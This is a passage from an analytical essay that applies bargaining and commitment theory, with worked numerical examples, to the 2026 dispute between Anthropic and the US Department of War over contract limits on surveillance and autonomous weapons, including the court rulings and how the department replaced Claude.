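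Anthropic published its refusal almost seven weeks after the memorandum, so the assumption that both sides commit at the same moment does not fit. A negotiator who sees that the other side is already bound should normally give way, because a second commitment can only produce a deadlock. Perhaps Anthropic doubted that the department was bound, or thought that public pressure might still move it. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic would have refused the unrestricted deal in any case. Amodei's repeated offers to help the department switch suppliers would be strange if the company were bluffing. If the department really preferred no deal to a restricted one, neither side's tactics caused the breakdown.

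The emails of early March are evidence against that last possibility. In the models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), the game ends once both sides have held firm. But Michael was still exchanging drafts five days after Hegseth called his decision final. The legal journalist Roger Parloff, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, wrote that Michael's email of 4 March asked only for a change to a prepositional phrase. A short phrase can decide what a contract permits, but this negotiation looks more like Dutta's later model, in which demands soften from one round to the next, than like one in which both sides were stuck at their opening demands.

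Two negotiators who have vowed in public not to move can still look for wording that each could describe as keeping its word, and the private talks probably made this easier. Parloff noted that The Information published Amodei's angry memo to his staff 17 minutes after Michael sent the email. Hegseth had already signed the designation by then, so the leak may not have been what ended the talks.

None of these models allows for such a punishment, because they treat the result of an impasse as fixed. Hegseth could make it much worse for Anthropic. In the worked example, the unrestricted deal is worth −15 to a lab with a breaking cost of 25. If the government can credibly threaten a penalty of more than 15 for refusing, the lab gives way despite its public promise. Anthropic refused even under threat of penalties, perhaps because it expected the courts to strike them down, or because it objected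 so strongly to the two uses that no penalty of that size would have changed its answer.

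## Why going public can provoke punishment

A company that announces a red line binds itself, but it also makes public what the government would concede by signing. Officials who would have accepted two exceptions in a contract few people read may refuse the same exceptions after newspapers have described them as a company's demand. They may also want to punish the company to deter other suppliers from doing the same.

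### What a government loses by yielding in public

A concession cost is what a government loses by being seen to yield to a company's public demand. Voters may think it weak, commanders may resent it, and other suppliers may ask for the same terms. Suppose that yielding in public costs the government an amount C in the worked example. The restricted deal is then worth 70 − C to it. Insisting on unrestricted use still gives it 100 − 50p on average, where p is the probability that the lab is truly bound. Yielding is at least as good when

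p ≥ (30 + C) / 50.

| Concession cost C | Value of yielding | How sure the government must be that the lab is bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60% |
| 10 | 60 | 80% |
| 20 | 50 | 100% |
| 30 | 40 | it never yields |

Once C exceeds 20, the restricted deal is worth less to the government than the 50 it gets from no deal. The government will then reject the deal even if it knows the lab is bound by its red line, so more credibility doesn't help the lab. Both sides would have gained from the same contract if they had signed it in private.

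Whether publicity helps the lab depends on which of its two effects is larger. Suppose officials who hear a private refusal think there is a 50 percent chance that the lab is bound, so they insist on unrestricted use. A public announcement raises their estimate to 90 percent. If C is 10, officials accept the restriction once they are 80 percent sure that the lab is bound, so the announcement works. If C is 16, they would have to be 92 percent sure, so they still insist on unrestricted use, and the lab has bound itself without getting the restriction.

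C also depends on what the government has already demanded. Anthropic's usage policy contained both limits when the department gave it a contract in July 2025, and the award did not look like a surrender because the department had not yet demanded anything else. After Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" term into contracts in January, accepting the same limits would have meant retreating from his own order. That order created a good part of the concession cost, and Amodei's public statements probably raised it further.

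### The case for refusing in private

In the standard theory of audience costs, leaders have to threaten in public because a private threat does not commit them to act. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) asked why private diplomacy sometimes works anyway. In his model, both the threatening state and the threatened state have domestic audiences. Secrecy makes the threat less credible but also protects the threatened state's leaders from their own public if they give in. Kurizaki found that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

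The worked example gives the same result. If officials think it 65 percent likely that a lab is bound, a private refusal wins the restricted deal, because they need only 60 percent. If the lab refuses in public and C is 25, it gets nothing, even if officials are certain it is bound. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) presents Kurizaki's argument with a slightly different emphasis, stressing that private threats avoid arousing the public in the threatened state. An aroused public would make C larger.

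Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada, when Britain still handled Canada's foreign affairs. President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he was ready to impose the American line by force. In 1903 the British member of the tribunal that settled the boundary voted with the Americans. Canadians were furious, but the British government could present the result as a judicial decision rather than admit that it had given way to a threat.

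A party may give up little credibility by keeping its red line private. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) describes a survey experiment in which 1,203 US citizens judged how willing countries in a crisis were to fight. They found public threats only slightly more credible than private ones. If going public raised the government's estimate of p by only five percentage points, a concession cost of 2.5 would cancel the benefit. But the respondents were ordinary citizens judging states, and officials may judge a supplier differently.

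A private refusal can also be credible without an audience, because the company has a reputation to protect. Trager cites work by the political scientist Anne Sartori on how this need makes threats in bargaining more believable. A company that bluffs an official in one negotiation will find it harder to convince him in the next, and defence suppliers tend to meet the same officials again.

Kurizaki's argument applies only if the secret lasts. Many people in a defence ministry and its contractors need to know what a model may be used for, and some of them will talk to reporters. Michael and Amodei were complaining in their emails about press coverage while they were still exchanging drafts. Tufts University, reporting on an event about secrecy in negotiations, noted that prolonged secrecy invites strategic leaks, true or false, and can leave the public feeling blindsided by the eventual deal.

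Privacy also helps only if the government would accept the restricted deal out of public view. Officials who will not let any supplier limit military operations would still prefer no deal. Michael's email about being "very close" suggests that he, at least, did not hold that view.

### Punishing one supplier to warn the rest

What a government would lose by conceding explains why it might refuse a deal, but not why it would go on to harm the company. Punishment burdens the government too. The department had to replace a model that Hegseth had praised, and its lawyers had to defend the penalties in two courts. A well-known explanation from economics is that punishing one challenger discourages the next.

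Reinhard Selten described the problem in 1978 with a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local business decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market, which leaves both with a modest profit, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. The chain would like to fight the first few competitors to frighten off the others. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so it would share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the nineteenth town would frighten nobody either. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so by strict logic the chain never fights. Selten did not find this convincing as a guide to behaviour, and wrote that he would fight the early competitors himself.

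David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a chain that dislikes price wars can still have good reason to fight them, if competitors think there is a small chance that it likes them. By fighting early on, it can pass for a chain that does. Suppose each competitor would gain as much by entering unopposed as it would lose in a price war. The last competitor stays out if it sees at least a one in two chance that the chain likes fighting. For the first of ten, a chance of about one in a thousand is enough, because the chain has so much to gain by looking tough to the other nine.

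The department had made similar awards to three other AI developers. In the worked example, each restricted contract is worth 30 less to the government than an unrestricted one. If yielding to one lab in public made each of three other suppliers 25 percentage points more likely to win the same restriction, the government's expected loss would be 3 × 0.25 × 30 = 22.5, which alone would push C past 20. Suppose that punishing the first lab reduces the government's payoff by another 15 through lawsuits and disruption. The punishment is worthwhile if it makes each of the other three at least 17 percentage points less likely to win a restriction.

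The political scientist Barbara Walter found evidence of this reasoning in how governments treat separatists. Governments were less willing to compromise with one movement when the country had more ethnic groups that might make similar demands later, and when the land those groups might claim was more valuable. In laboratory experiments that Walter ran with Dustin Tingley, players generally invested in a tough reputation and benefited from it, although some did not respond to the number of future challengers as the theory predicts. The department also faced several parties who could make the same demand and wanted one answer for all of them, although an AI supplier poses no threat comparable to the loss of territory.

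A punishment can warn other companies only if they see it. Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment on social media before the department had begun the formal process of making the required findings. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California thought this made little sense "except as an attempt to swiftly make a public example" of Anthropic. She presumed that the intended audience was other AI companies and defence contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Henderson's dissent, in which she wrote that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

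The technology trade association TechNet and other industry groups argued in a brief to the appeals court that the government's actions threatened their members' freedom of speech (TechNet, 2026). Trade groups also told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

It is less clear that the example will deter anyone for long. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which an official trying to isolate the company would not have wanted. Kreps and Wilson's model also has no courts that can overturn the chain store's punishments. If a court cancels a punishment, later suppliers learn that the government is willing to fight, but also that the fight may harm them less than they feared. And angry officials may write much the same posts as officials trying to deter other suppliers, so the posts alone do not establish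 that anyone in the government reasoned like Selten's chain store.

### Two courts on the cause

The First Amendment bars US officials from punishing people for protected speech, so Anthropic had to show that its public statements, and not just its refusal of a contract term, had led to the penalties. The two courts disagreed about this, although they had much the same evidence.

Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The department had worked under the two limits for two years, and nobody mentioned a supply chain designation until the press had reported the dispute. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin had more direct evidence in Michael's memo, where he complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and was using the negotiations for public relations. Trump and Hegseth both accused the company of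 trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because in private Anthropic had been respectful and had offered to help the department change suppliers.

The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties anyway, which is harder than proving that it could have. Its lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. The first of Lin's two main reasons for rejecting this was that the government now feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so accepting the terms would not have spared the company the penalties. This reason is not very persuasive, because what lawyers argued months later is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February, when he was still offering Anthropic the chance to accept.

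Lin's other reason is stronger. Officials were trading contract language with Anthropic by email while their superiors threatened the company and then punished it in public. Lin inferred that the government objected more to the company's publicity than to its position on the contract. She thought it plausible that the government would have "quietly made a deal" after the punishment. Such a deal would not establish that a quieter company would have got its two exceptions in the first place. In terms of the chain-store argument, a government that has just made a public example of a company can compromise without losing its reputation for toughness, as long as the compromise stays quiet.

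Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but he saw "no causal connection between the two" (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had still given it a contract. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January, and acted only after Anthropic refused the term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, and pointed out that the post also complained about how Anthropic did business and demanded full access to its models. In an April order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the panel had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation. Henderson did not decide the speech question,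 because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

The timing of the last few days cannot show whether the refusal or its publication provoked the penalties, because Amodei did both in a single statement. The ultimatum is better evidence, and it supports Katsas's view. Hegseth threatened the penalties two days before that statement and did not suggest that he would spare the company if it refused privately. However, the dispute had been in the news for weeks, so earlier publicity may have prompted the threat.

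A longer view of the relationship helps somewhat.

| Period | What Anthropic said in public | What it refused | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to summer 2025 | general advocacy of AI safety | nothing yet demanded | gave it clearance and a contract |
| fall 2025 to early January 2026 | the same | to drop the two limits, in private talks | kept negotiating |
| January to 24 February | essay and interview, amid press reports of the talks | the same | issued an ultimatum |
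| 26 and 27 February | a refusal addressed to everyone | the same, shortly before a deadline | imposed the penalties |

Anthropic was not penalized for advocacy without a refusal, or for several months of refusing in private. The penalties came when it did both. The chain-store argument predicts this, because a government does not need to make an example of a refusal that other suppliers have not heard about, and a company that only publishes essays has not refused anything. The table can't rule out the simpler explanation that the department was waiting for a final answer, since the private refusals of 2025 were part of a negotiation.

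If both the refusal and the publicity were necessary for the penalties, each court identified a real cause. Different burdens of proof may then explain part of their disagreement. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted without the speech, while Katsas held that Anthropic had failed to prove that speech caused the exclusion at all. The judges also focused on different speech. Katsas's timeline mostly concerns Anthropic's general advocacy, which the department had tolerated for years. Lin was more concerned with the company's public account of this dispute.

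Katsas and Lin were also judging different penalties. Katsas considered an exclusion from the department's supply chain, which is a fairly natural response to a supplier refusing a term the department thinks essential. Lin also had to explain a ban across the whole government and a boycott by every defence contractor. In her March order, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she noted that everyone agreed the department could stop using Claude, and that the case was about what happened when the government "went further". On the evidence so far, Anthropic probably lost the department's business because of its refusal, and publicity was probably a large part of the reason the penalties went so far beyond that.

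### Refusing quietly or in public

A company's best choice depends on which court is right. Suppose a company sincerely objects to the disputed uses. Its payoff is 40 if the government yields, 0 if the government simply declines to buy, and −30 if the government punishes it. Suppose also that a quiet refusal has a 30 percent chance of success.

If officials punish only public refusals, as Lin's findings suggest, the quiet refusal is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12 on average. A public refusal that brings punishment whenever it fails would have to succeed 60 percent of the time to match that. If officials punish any final refusal, as Katsas's findings suggest, the quiet refusal is worth 12 − 0.7 × 30 = −9 on average. Going public is then better for the lab if it improves the chance of success at all.

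A court can strike down a punishment that officials impose on a company for its speech. If they are punishing it for refusing a term, the company can still say what it likes in public, but the First Amendment will not protect it from the consequences of refusing. A company that kept silent in public would also find it harder to claim retaliation for its speech, though it might still have some claim, since Lin counted what Anthropic told the department in private as protected speech too.

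Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the appeals court's broad reading of the statute could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes. Katsas found that publicity had not caused the exclusion, and if he was right, such caution would be pointless. But contractors' lawyers can also read Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for distrusting the company.

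Private criticism carries some risk too. As part of the case against Anthropic, Michael's memo also cited an executive's private question about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court file said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the operation on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

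Some observers blame Anthropic's manner more than its policies. A June 2026 opinion column in Semafor argued that the company did not fundamentally oppose the administration's economic goals but had misjudged how to talk to officials and the public about its business. Its example was Amodei's warnings about unemployment, which did not concern weapons or surveillance. If the argument is right, a company might provoke less anger with the same red line by publishing it as an ordinary usage policy well before any dispute, and then refusing a specific demand by email.

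Refusing quietly gives up much of what makes a red line useful as a commitment device. It helps only a lab that really objects to the disputed uses or can appear to. Even a sincere lab loses the protection that a published line offers against its own later change of mind, because it could sign an unrestricted contract without the public learning that it had once refused.

Secrecy also prevents the public from judging the terms. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's objections to a contract were not a matter of public concern. Lin replied that the company was discussing "the appropriate limits on the government's use of frontier AI technology". Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned her that the penalties would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. If Anthropic had refused only by email and lost the contract, few Americans would have known that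 their government had insisted on terms without an exception for mass surveillance. Technology companies fought some earlier disputes over user data in secret, and their customers learned about them only years later. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, could object within a day because the company had announced its agreement with the department.

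## Rival suppliers and other customers

OpenAI's agreement of 27 February gave the Department of War another supplier, so the department would lose less by doing without Claude. Anthropic had many other customers. Such alternatives partly determine what a red line can achieve, but a better alternative does not always get a bargainer better terms.

### When an alternative matters

In Muthoo's example of a house sale, a rival offer of £55,000 makes no difference to a seller who can already expect £60,000. Economists call this the outside-option principle. An alternative changes the bargain only if it is worth more than the deal the bargainer could already expect. Otherwise the bargainer would lose by carrying out a threat to leave, and the other side knows it.

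*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives an exact model of how outside options affect a bargain. Two equally patient players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and each round of delay multiplies its value by δ, a number slightly below 1. A player who has just refused an offer may leave and take her outside option. If neither has a good one, the player who makes the first offer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.95, that is about 51 and 49 percent. The division stays the same if the second player could get 40 percent elsewhere, but if she could get 60 percent, the first player has to give her 60 and keeps 40.

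Economists had often assumed instead that bargainers split their gains over their alternatives evenly, so a player who could get 40 percent elsewhere would get 70 percent of the deal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory in *An Outside Option Experiment*, and the outside-option principle predicted the results well.

The principle applies to bargainers who can choose whether to leave. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes settling out of impatience with delay from settling out of fear that the talks will break down. If talks can break down against both negotiators' wishes, even poor alternatives affect the terms, because the two sides may be left with them. Michael and Amodei faced that kind of risk, since Hegseth or the President could end the talks with a post.

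The outcome also depends on when a player can leave. In the standard model, she can leave only after hearing an offer, so her opponent always has a last chance to keep her. Avner Shaked studied a version in which she can leave as soon as the other player rejects her own offer, as a dealer might on the telephone. She can then call her offer final, but the other player believes her only in some equilibria. Hegseth's ultimatum had much the same form, and the theory does not determine whether Anthropic should have believed it.

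### Better alternatives in the worked example

The government in the worked example gets 50 if there is no deal. Suppose a rival lab offers a model almost as good, with no limits on its use, and this raises the government's no-deal payoff to 80. The restricted deal is worth only 70 to the government, so it will not accept it even if it is certain the lab is bound by its red line. Without the red line, the lab could have signed an unrestricted contract and got 10. The breaking cost of 25 is larger than that gain, so the lab refuses and gets 0. The government is also worse off, getting 80 instead of 100.

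A rival can weaken a red line without being that good. If the government is certain that the lab is bound, raising the government's no-deal payoff from 50 to 65 changes nothing, as the outside-option principle implies. But if the government is unsure, the higher payoff means it has less to lose by insisting on unrestricted use, so it must be more confident that the lab is bound before it will accept the restriction.

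| Government's payoff from no deal | How sure it must be that the lab is bound |
|---|---|
| 50 | 60% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 65 | 86% |
| 70 | 100% |
| 80 | it never yields |

Suppose instead that the government's no-deal payoff is 50 again, but the lab has found other customers, which raises its own no-deal payoff from 0 to 15. An unrestricted deal is worth only 10 to the lab, so it would refuse one even without announcing a red line. The government must then choose between a restricted deal worth 70 and no deal worth 50, and it accepts the restriction. A public red line would inform the government but would not bind the lab, which already had sufficient reason to refuse. Published sales figures might inform the government just as well.

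The lab might still want to bind itself, because a government can drive customers away. A penalty of more than 5 would bring the lab's no-deal payoff below 10, and it would give in. With a breaking cost of 25, it would give in only if the penalty exceeded 30.

If the government's alternative improves to 80 and the lab's to 15, no deal is better for both sides than parting. They can then part without an impasse in the strict sense.

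### How the department replaced Claude

The department had no ready substitute for Claude in classified work, although Hegseth had talked in February of many other vendors. According to Fortune (2026), Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized in classified settings, and Michael said the department's leaders had a "whoa moment" when he warned them how dependent they were.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Claude was the "single most widely deployed AI system in the U.S. military". One of its main uses was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters on 4 March that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude, so it could not simply switch to another model.

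The department then assembled its alternatives over about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | OpenAI announces its agreement |
| 17 March | the department's chief AI officer says it will take more than a month to begin replacing Claude in operations in Iran |
| 1 May | the department announces agreements with eight companies for classified networks |
| 31 August | Grok and ChatGPT join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil |
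| 10 September | Michael says that about 90 percent of classified work has moved |

The March estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The War Department's May announcement listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gave the purpose as "lawful operational use". The press had reported Google's agreement earlier that week, and OpenAI and SpaceX already had some models in military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

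Not all eight agreements provided a replacement for Claude, since several of the companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) also reported that some of the companies were still finalizing details, and that the department had not disclosed when the models would be available or what it would pay. GenAI.mil, the platform that had started the dispute, did not get two more companies' models until the end of August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

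The figure of 90 percent is Michael's own, and he gave it while the department was defending its penalties in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Another official was less satisfied, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil rather than the models, because users there could not build agents or connect the models to their email.

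In February the department's alternatives were poor, at least for classified work. It may have refused the two exceptions because it valued a restricted contract even less. The six-month phase-out also meant that the department did not immediately lose Claude by breaking off the talks. Without a deal, it could keep using Claude for those months and then switch to its rivals, which is much better than having no model during a war.

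Amodei's offers to help with the transition improved that alternative further. The offers were responsible because soldiers were relying on the model, but they weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. In the worked example, raising the government's no-deal payoff from 50 to 60 would raise the certainty it needs from 60 to 75 percent.

Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading model can change every month or even every week. Using several models would be sensible without any dispute, but it will also strengthen the department in later ones, because a supplier that draws a new red line will threaten only part of the department's work. The department has also tried to get models that refuse less. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely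 Say No* that it wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". For the department, a rival that accepts its contract terms and also trains its model to refuse less is a better replacement than one that only accepts the terms.

### The government's interest in Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for finding and fixing security flaws, less than six weeks after the President ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. According to news reports in the record of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office soon began writing procedures that would let agencies use the model. NASA, which had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services around the end of February, began deploying it. The National Security Agency was reportedly still using Mythos when the department announced its eight new suppliers in May.

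Judge Lin treated this interest as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also affects the bargaining, because an alternative may be adequate for some tasks but not others. A department that can replace Claude for summarizing intelligence may have nothing as good as Mythos for finding weaknesses in software. A supplier that has lost one negotiation can therefore regain some leverage with a better product, at least until its rivals catch up.

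Defensive cybersecurity also involves neither of the two disputed uses. Anthropic could supply Mythos for it without giving up a red line, and the restrictions would not keep officials from anything they wanted to do. The government's interest in Mythos is therefore weak evidence that it would accept the restrictions on work they would limit. Price is another reason for caution. Anthropic told the court that it had committed substantial resources to this work at no cost to its national security customers, and agencies may accept free help from a company even if they would concede nothing to it.

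The government also includes several buyers with different views. The Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklist of Anthropic in early September, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had commented on the company. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on Anthropic. Agencies that had never demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses could work with it without backing down. Restoring the Pentagon's contract would have meant reversing a decision that Hegseth had called final.

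### Anthropic's other customers

The department's two-year agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic had forecast that the full set of penalties would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. To lose even $2 billion, Anthropic must have expected to earn at least that much, so the agreement can have supplied no more than about 5 percent of its revenue. This comparison leaves out the money Anthropic earned from defence work through partners such as Palantir.

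Anthropic therefore resembled the lab with a no-deal payoff of 15. If it stood to lose only the agreement, it could refuse the department's terms without having committed itself publicly, and the department could have worked this out. The department was unlikely to change Anthropic's mind by threatening to take away $100 million a year, though it might by threatening the company's other business.

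Some of Anthropic's other customers also depended on the Pentagon. Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defence start-ups, said that 10 companies in its portfolio had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes him as saying that companies with large defence contracts interpret the requirements very strictly. By his account, they gave up Claude for defence work, a narrower step than the complete break Hegseth had ordered.

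Big contractors had little reason to resist on Anthropic's behalf. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Duffy complained that Boeing, Lockheed, Palantir, Amazon, Google and others had said almost nothing in public, and thought their silence would set a precedent that the government could later use against them. But any company that spoke up would have risked its own contracts for a benefit shared by all of them. A lab that wants to be able to refuse a government needs customers who do not sell to that government, and total revenue is a poor guide to how many such customers it has.

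### Why one holdout is not enough

The department's alternatives to Claude were mostly other labs' models. If those labs had insisted on the same two exceptions, the department could not have avoided them by switching. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) shows how much can depend on whether everyone must consent.

In one bargaining model, a group, such as the member states of the European Union, must agree on how to share a benefit. In each round, every player can vow to reject any proposal that gives her less than a certain share. Each vow binds with the same probability. One player then makes a proposal and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, the group tries again later, when the benefit is worth less.

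Suppose there are three players, each vow has a 70 percent chance of binding, and each round of delay loses 10 percent of the value. If the decision must be unanimous, there is an equilibrium in which each player demands about 45 percent. The proposer cannot satisfy two voters who are both bound, so 49 percent of rounds end without agreement. If only one voter is bound, she gets her 45 percent and the other two players get about 27 percent each. Another equilibrium, with smaller demands and immediate agreement, also exists for three players if vows bind at least half the time. Agreement becomes harder as the number of players grows.

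Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so she makes her offer to whichever player demands less. In the same example, she can get that vote by offering 30 percent. A player who demands 45 percent is left out and gets nothing. Players therefore undercut each other until nobody demands more than she could expect to get by waiting, and the group agrees at once. Miettinen and Vanberg find that this happens under any rule short of unanimity. In a group of 20, requiring 19 votes instead of 20 is enough.

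A government that needs one good model is like a proposer who needs one more vote. If three of four equally capable labs refuse unrestricted use, the government can buy from the fourth, so the three may get no more by refusing together than one would by refusing alone. A red line becomes much stronger only when all four labs adopt it.

The comparison has limits, because Miettinen and Vanberg model voting, not a market. Their players are alike and divide a fixed sum, whereas labs differ in quality and have other customers. The department may also want several models at once, and it would still be worse off without a lab whose model was far ahead. Miettinen and Vanberg also treat quick agreement as a success and recommend majority rule for that reason, but a lab that objects to mass surveillance is unlikely to welcome a quick agreement to permit it.

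Even a line that every lab has drawn works only if the government is quite confident that each lab will hold it. Suppose the government in the worked example can choose among four equally good models. It gets 100 if even one lab gives in, 70 if it accepts the restriction, and only 30 if it has none of the models. It should therefore yield if the chance that all four labs are bound is at least 30/70, or about 43 percent. This is lower than the 60 percent threshold for a single lab, but if the labs' resolve is independent, each must be about 81 percent likely to be bound. With eight labs, the figure rises to 90 percent.

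The labs would also be tempted to drop their restrictions. If four labs shared the restricted business equally, each would get a quarter of 40, or 10. A lab could get the same 10 by taking the whole unrestricted contract. With five labs, each share would fall to 8, so a lab would do better by defecting. A public promise reduces this temptation because a lab that broke it would also incur the breaking cost.

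### Ways to make a line common

Labs can publish similar red lines without any agreement between them, but they share a line only if each would lose a contract rather than cross it. According to Duffy, OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are close to Anthropic's exceptions. The department still signed with OpenAI and penalized Anthropic, so in practice the two companies had not refused the same thing, although how far they differed depends on the wording of OpenAI's agreement.

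The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter in February were worried about this problem. A letter signed by employees of several companies can make it more damaging to break a red line at the labs most likely to give in. But the signers could not bind their employers, both of which had reached agreements with the department by 1 May. By then the department had won broad acceptance of its preferred term, and any supplier that objected knew that its rivals had already signed agreements.

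The labs could go further and promise one another not to sell without the two restrictions, but this would be risky under US antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, even though the customer was a government and many people agreed that the fees were too low. In 1978 the Court had rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

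A court might judge an agreement about permitted uses more leniently than one about fees. Few companies would want to test this, especially because the Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, answers to the same President as the Department of War. Under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, the President can shield some agreements between companies from antitrust claims, but he is unlikely to do so for companies resisting his administration's terms.

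Labs have two options that are safer under antitrust law. A lab may independently copy a rival's published restriction, which is one advantage of announcing a red line over refusing quietly. Labs may also lobby together for a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not prohibit competitors from jointly petitioning the government.

A law would solve most of the problems with a shared red line. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance of Americans with AI, an all-lawful-uses clause would no longer permit it, whichever lab had signed the contract. No rival could win business by offering it, and officials could accept the limit without appearing to yield to a company. A law would also cover open-source models, which Michael said the department had begun to bring in with the May agreements. A department that runs such a model on its own computers, under a licence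 with no limits on use, does not need the developer's consent. Once one of those models is good enough, the remaining labs cannot keep a restriction in place by agreeing among themselves.

Congress was slow to take up the question. When the talks broke down in February, its main contribution was a letter in which four senators, the senior Republican and Democrat on military policy and on defence spending, asked both sides to keep negotiating. Duffy argued that Congress should set the legal limits on AI in war and surveillance, rather than leaving them to a company's terms of service, and wanted it to make clear that officials may not punish American companies with powers meant for use against foreign adversaries.

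An earlier bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have addressed part of Amodei's concern about surveillance by stopping police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. On weapons, a 2023 department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is weaker than a ban, and a Secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

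European law would not have helped either. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, notes that the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European lab that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on. Constantin also reports that Michael suggested in September that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms from unconstrained lawful use.

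Labs that ask for legislation also take a risk, because legislators may side with the department. Congress could write the all-lawful-uses clause into procurement law, and a lab that kept its red lines would then have to give up all federal customers.

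## How a line is worded and who can tell when it is crossed

OpenAI and Anthropic worded similar limits differently. Wording affects both whether a government will sign and whether anyone can recognize a breach, and a red line binds a company only if someone can.

In the worked example, the lab with a breaking cost of 25 refuses the unrestricted deal because signing would gain it only 10. But the lab loses the 25 only if its audiences find out what it signed. If the chance of that is 30 percent, its expected loss is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so it does better by signing. The lab does better by refusing only if the chance of exposure is above 40 percent.

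### Sharp lines and small steps

Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgement about when to carry it out. Once a threat has failed, both sides would usually prefer an excuse to drop it, and a vague limit gives them one. The other side can see this in advance and will take the threat less seriously. Schelling therefore recommended tying threats to visible acts, even slightly arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. Promises also need to be tied to something visible, which is why an employer who cannot observe a salesman's effort pays him a commission on sales.

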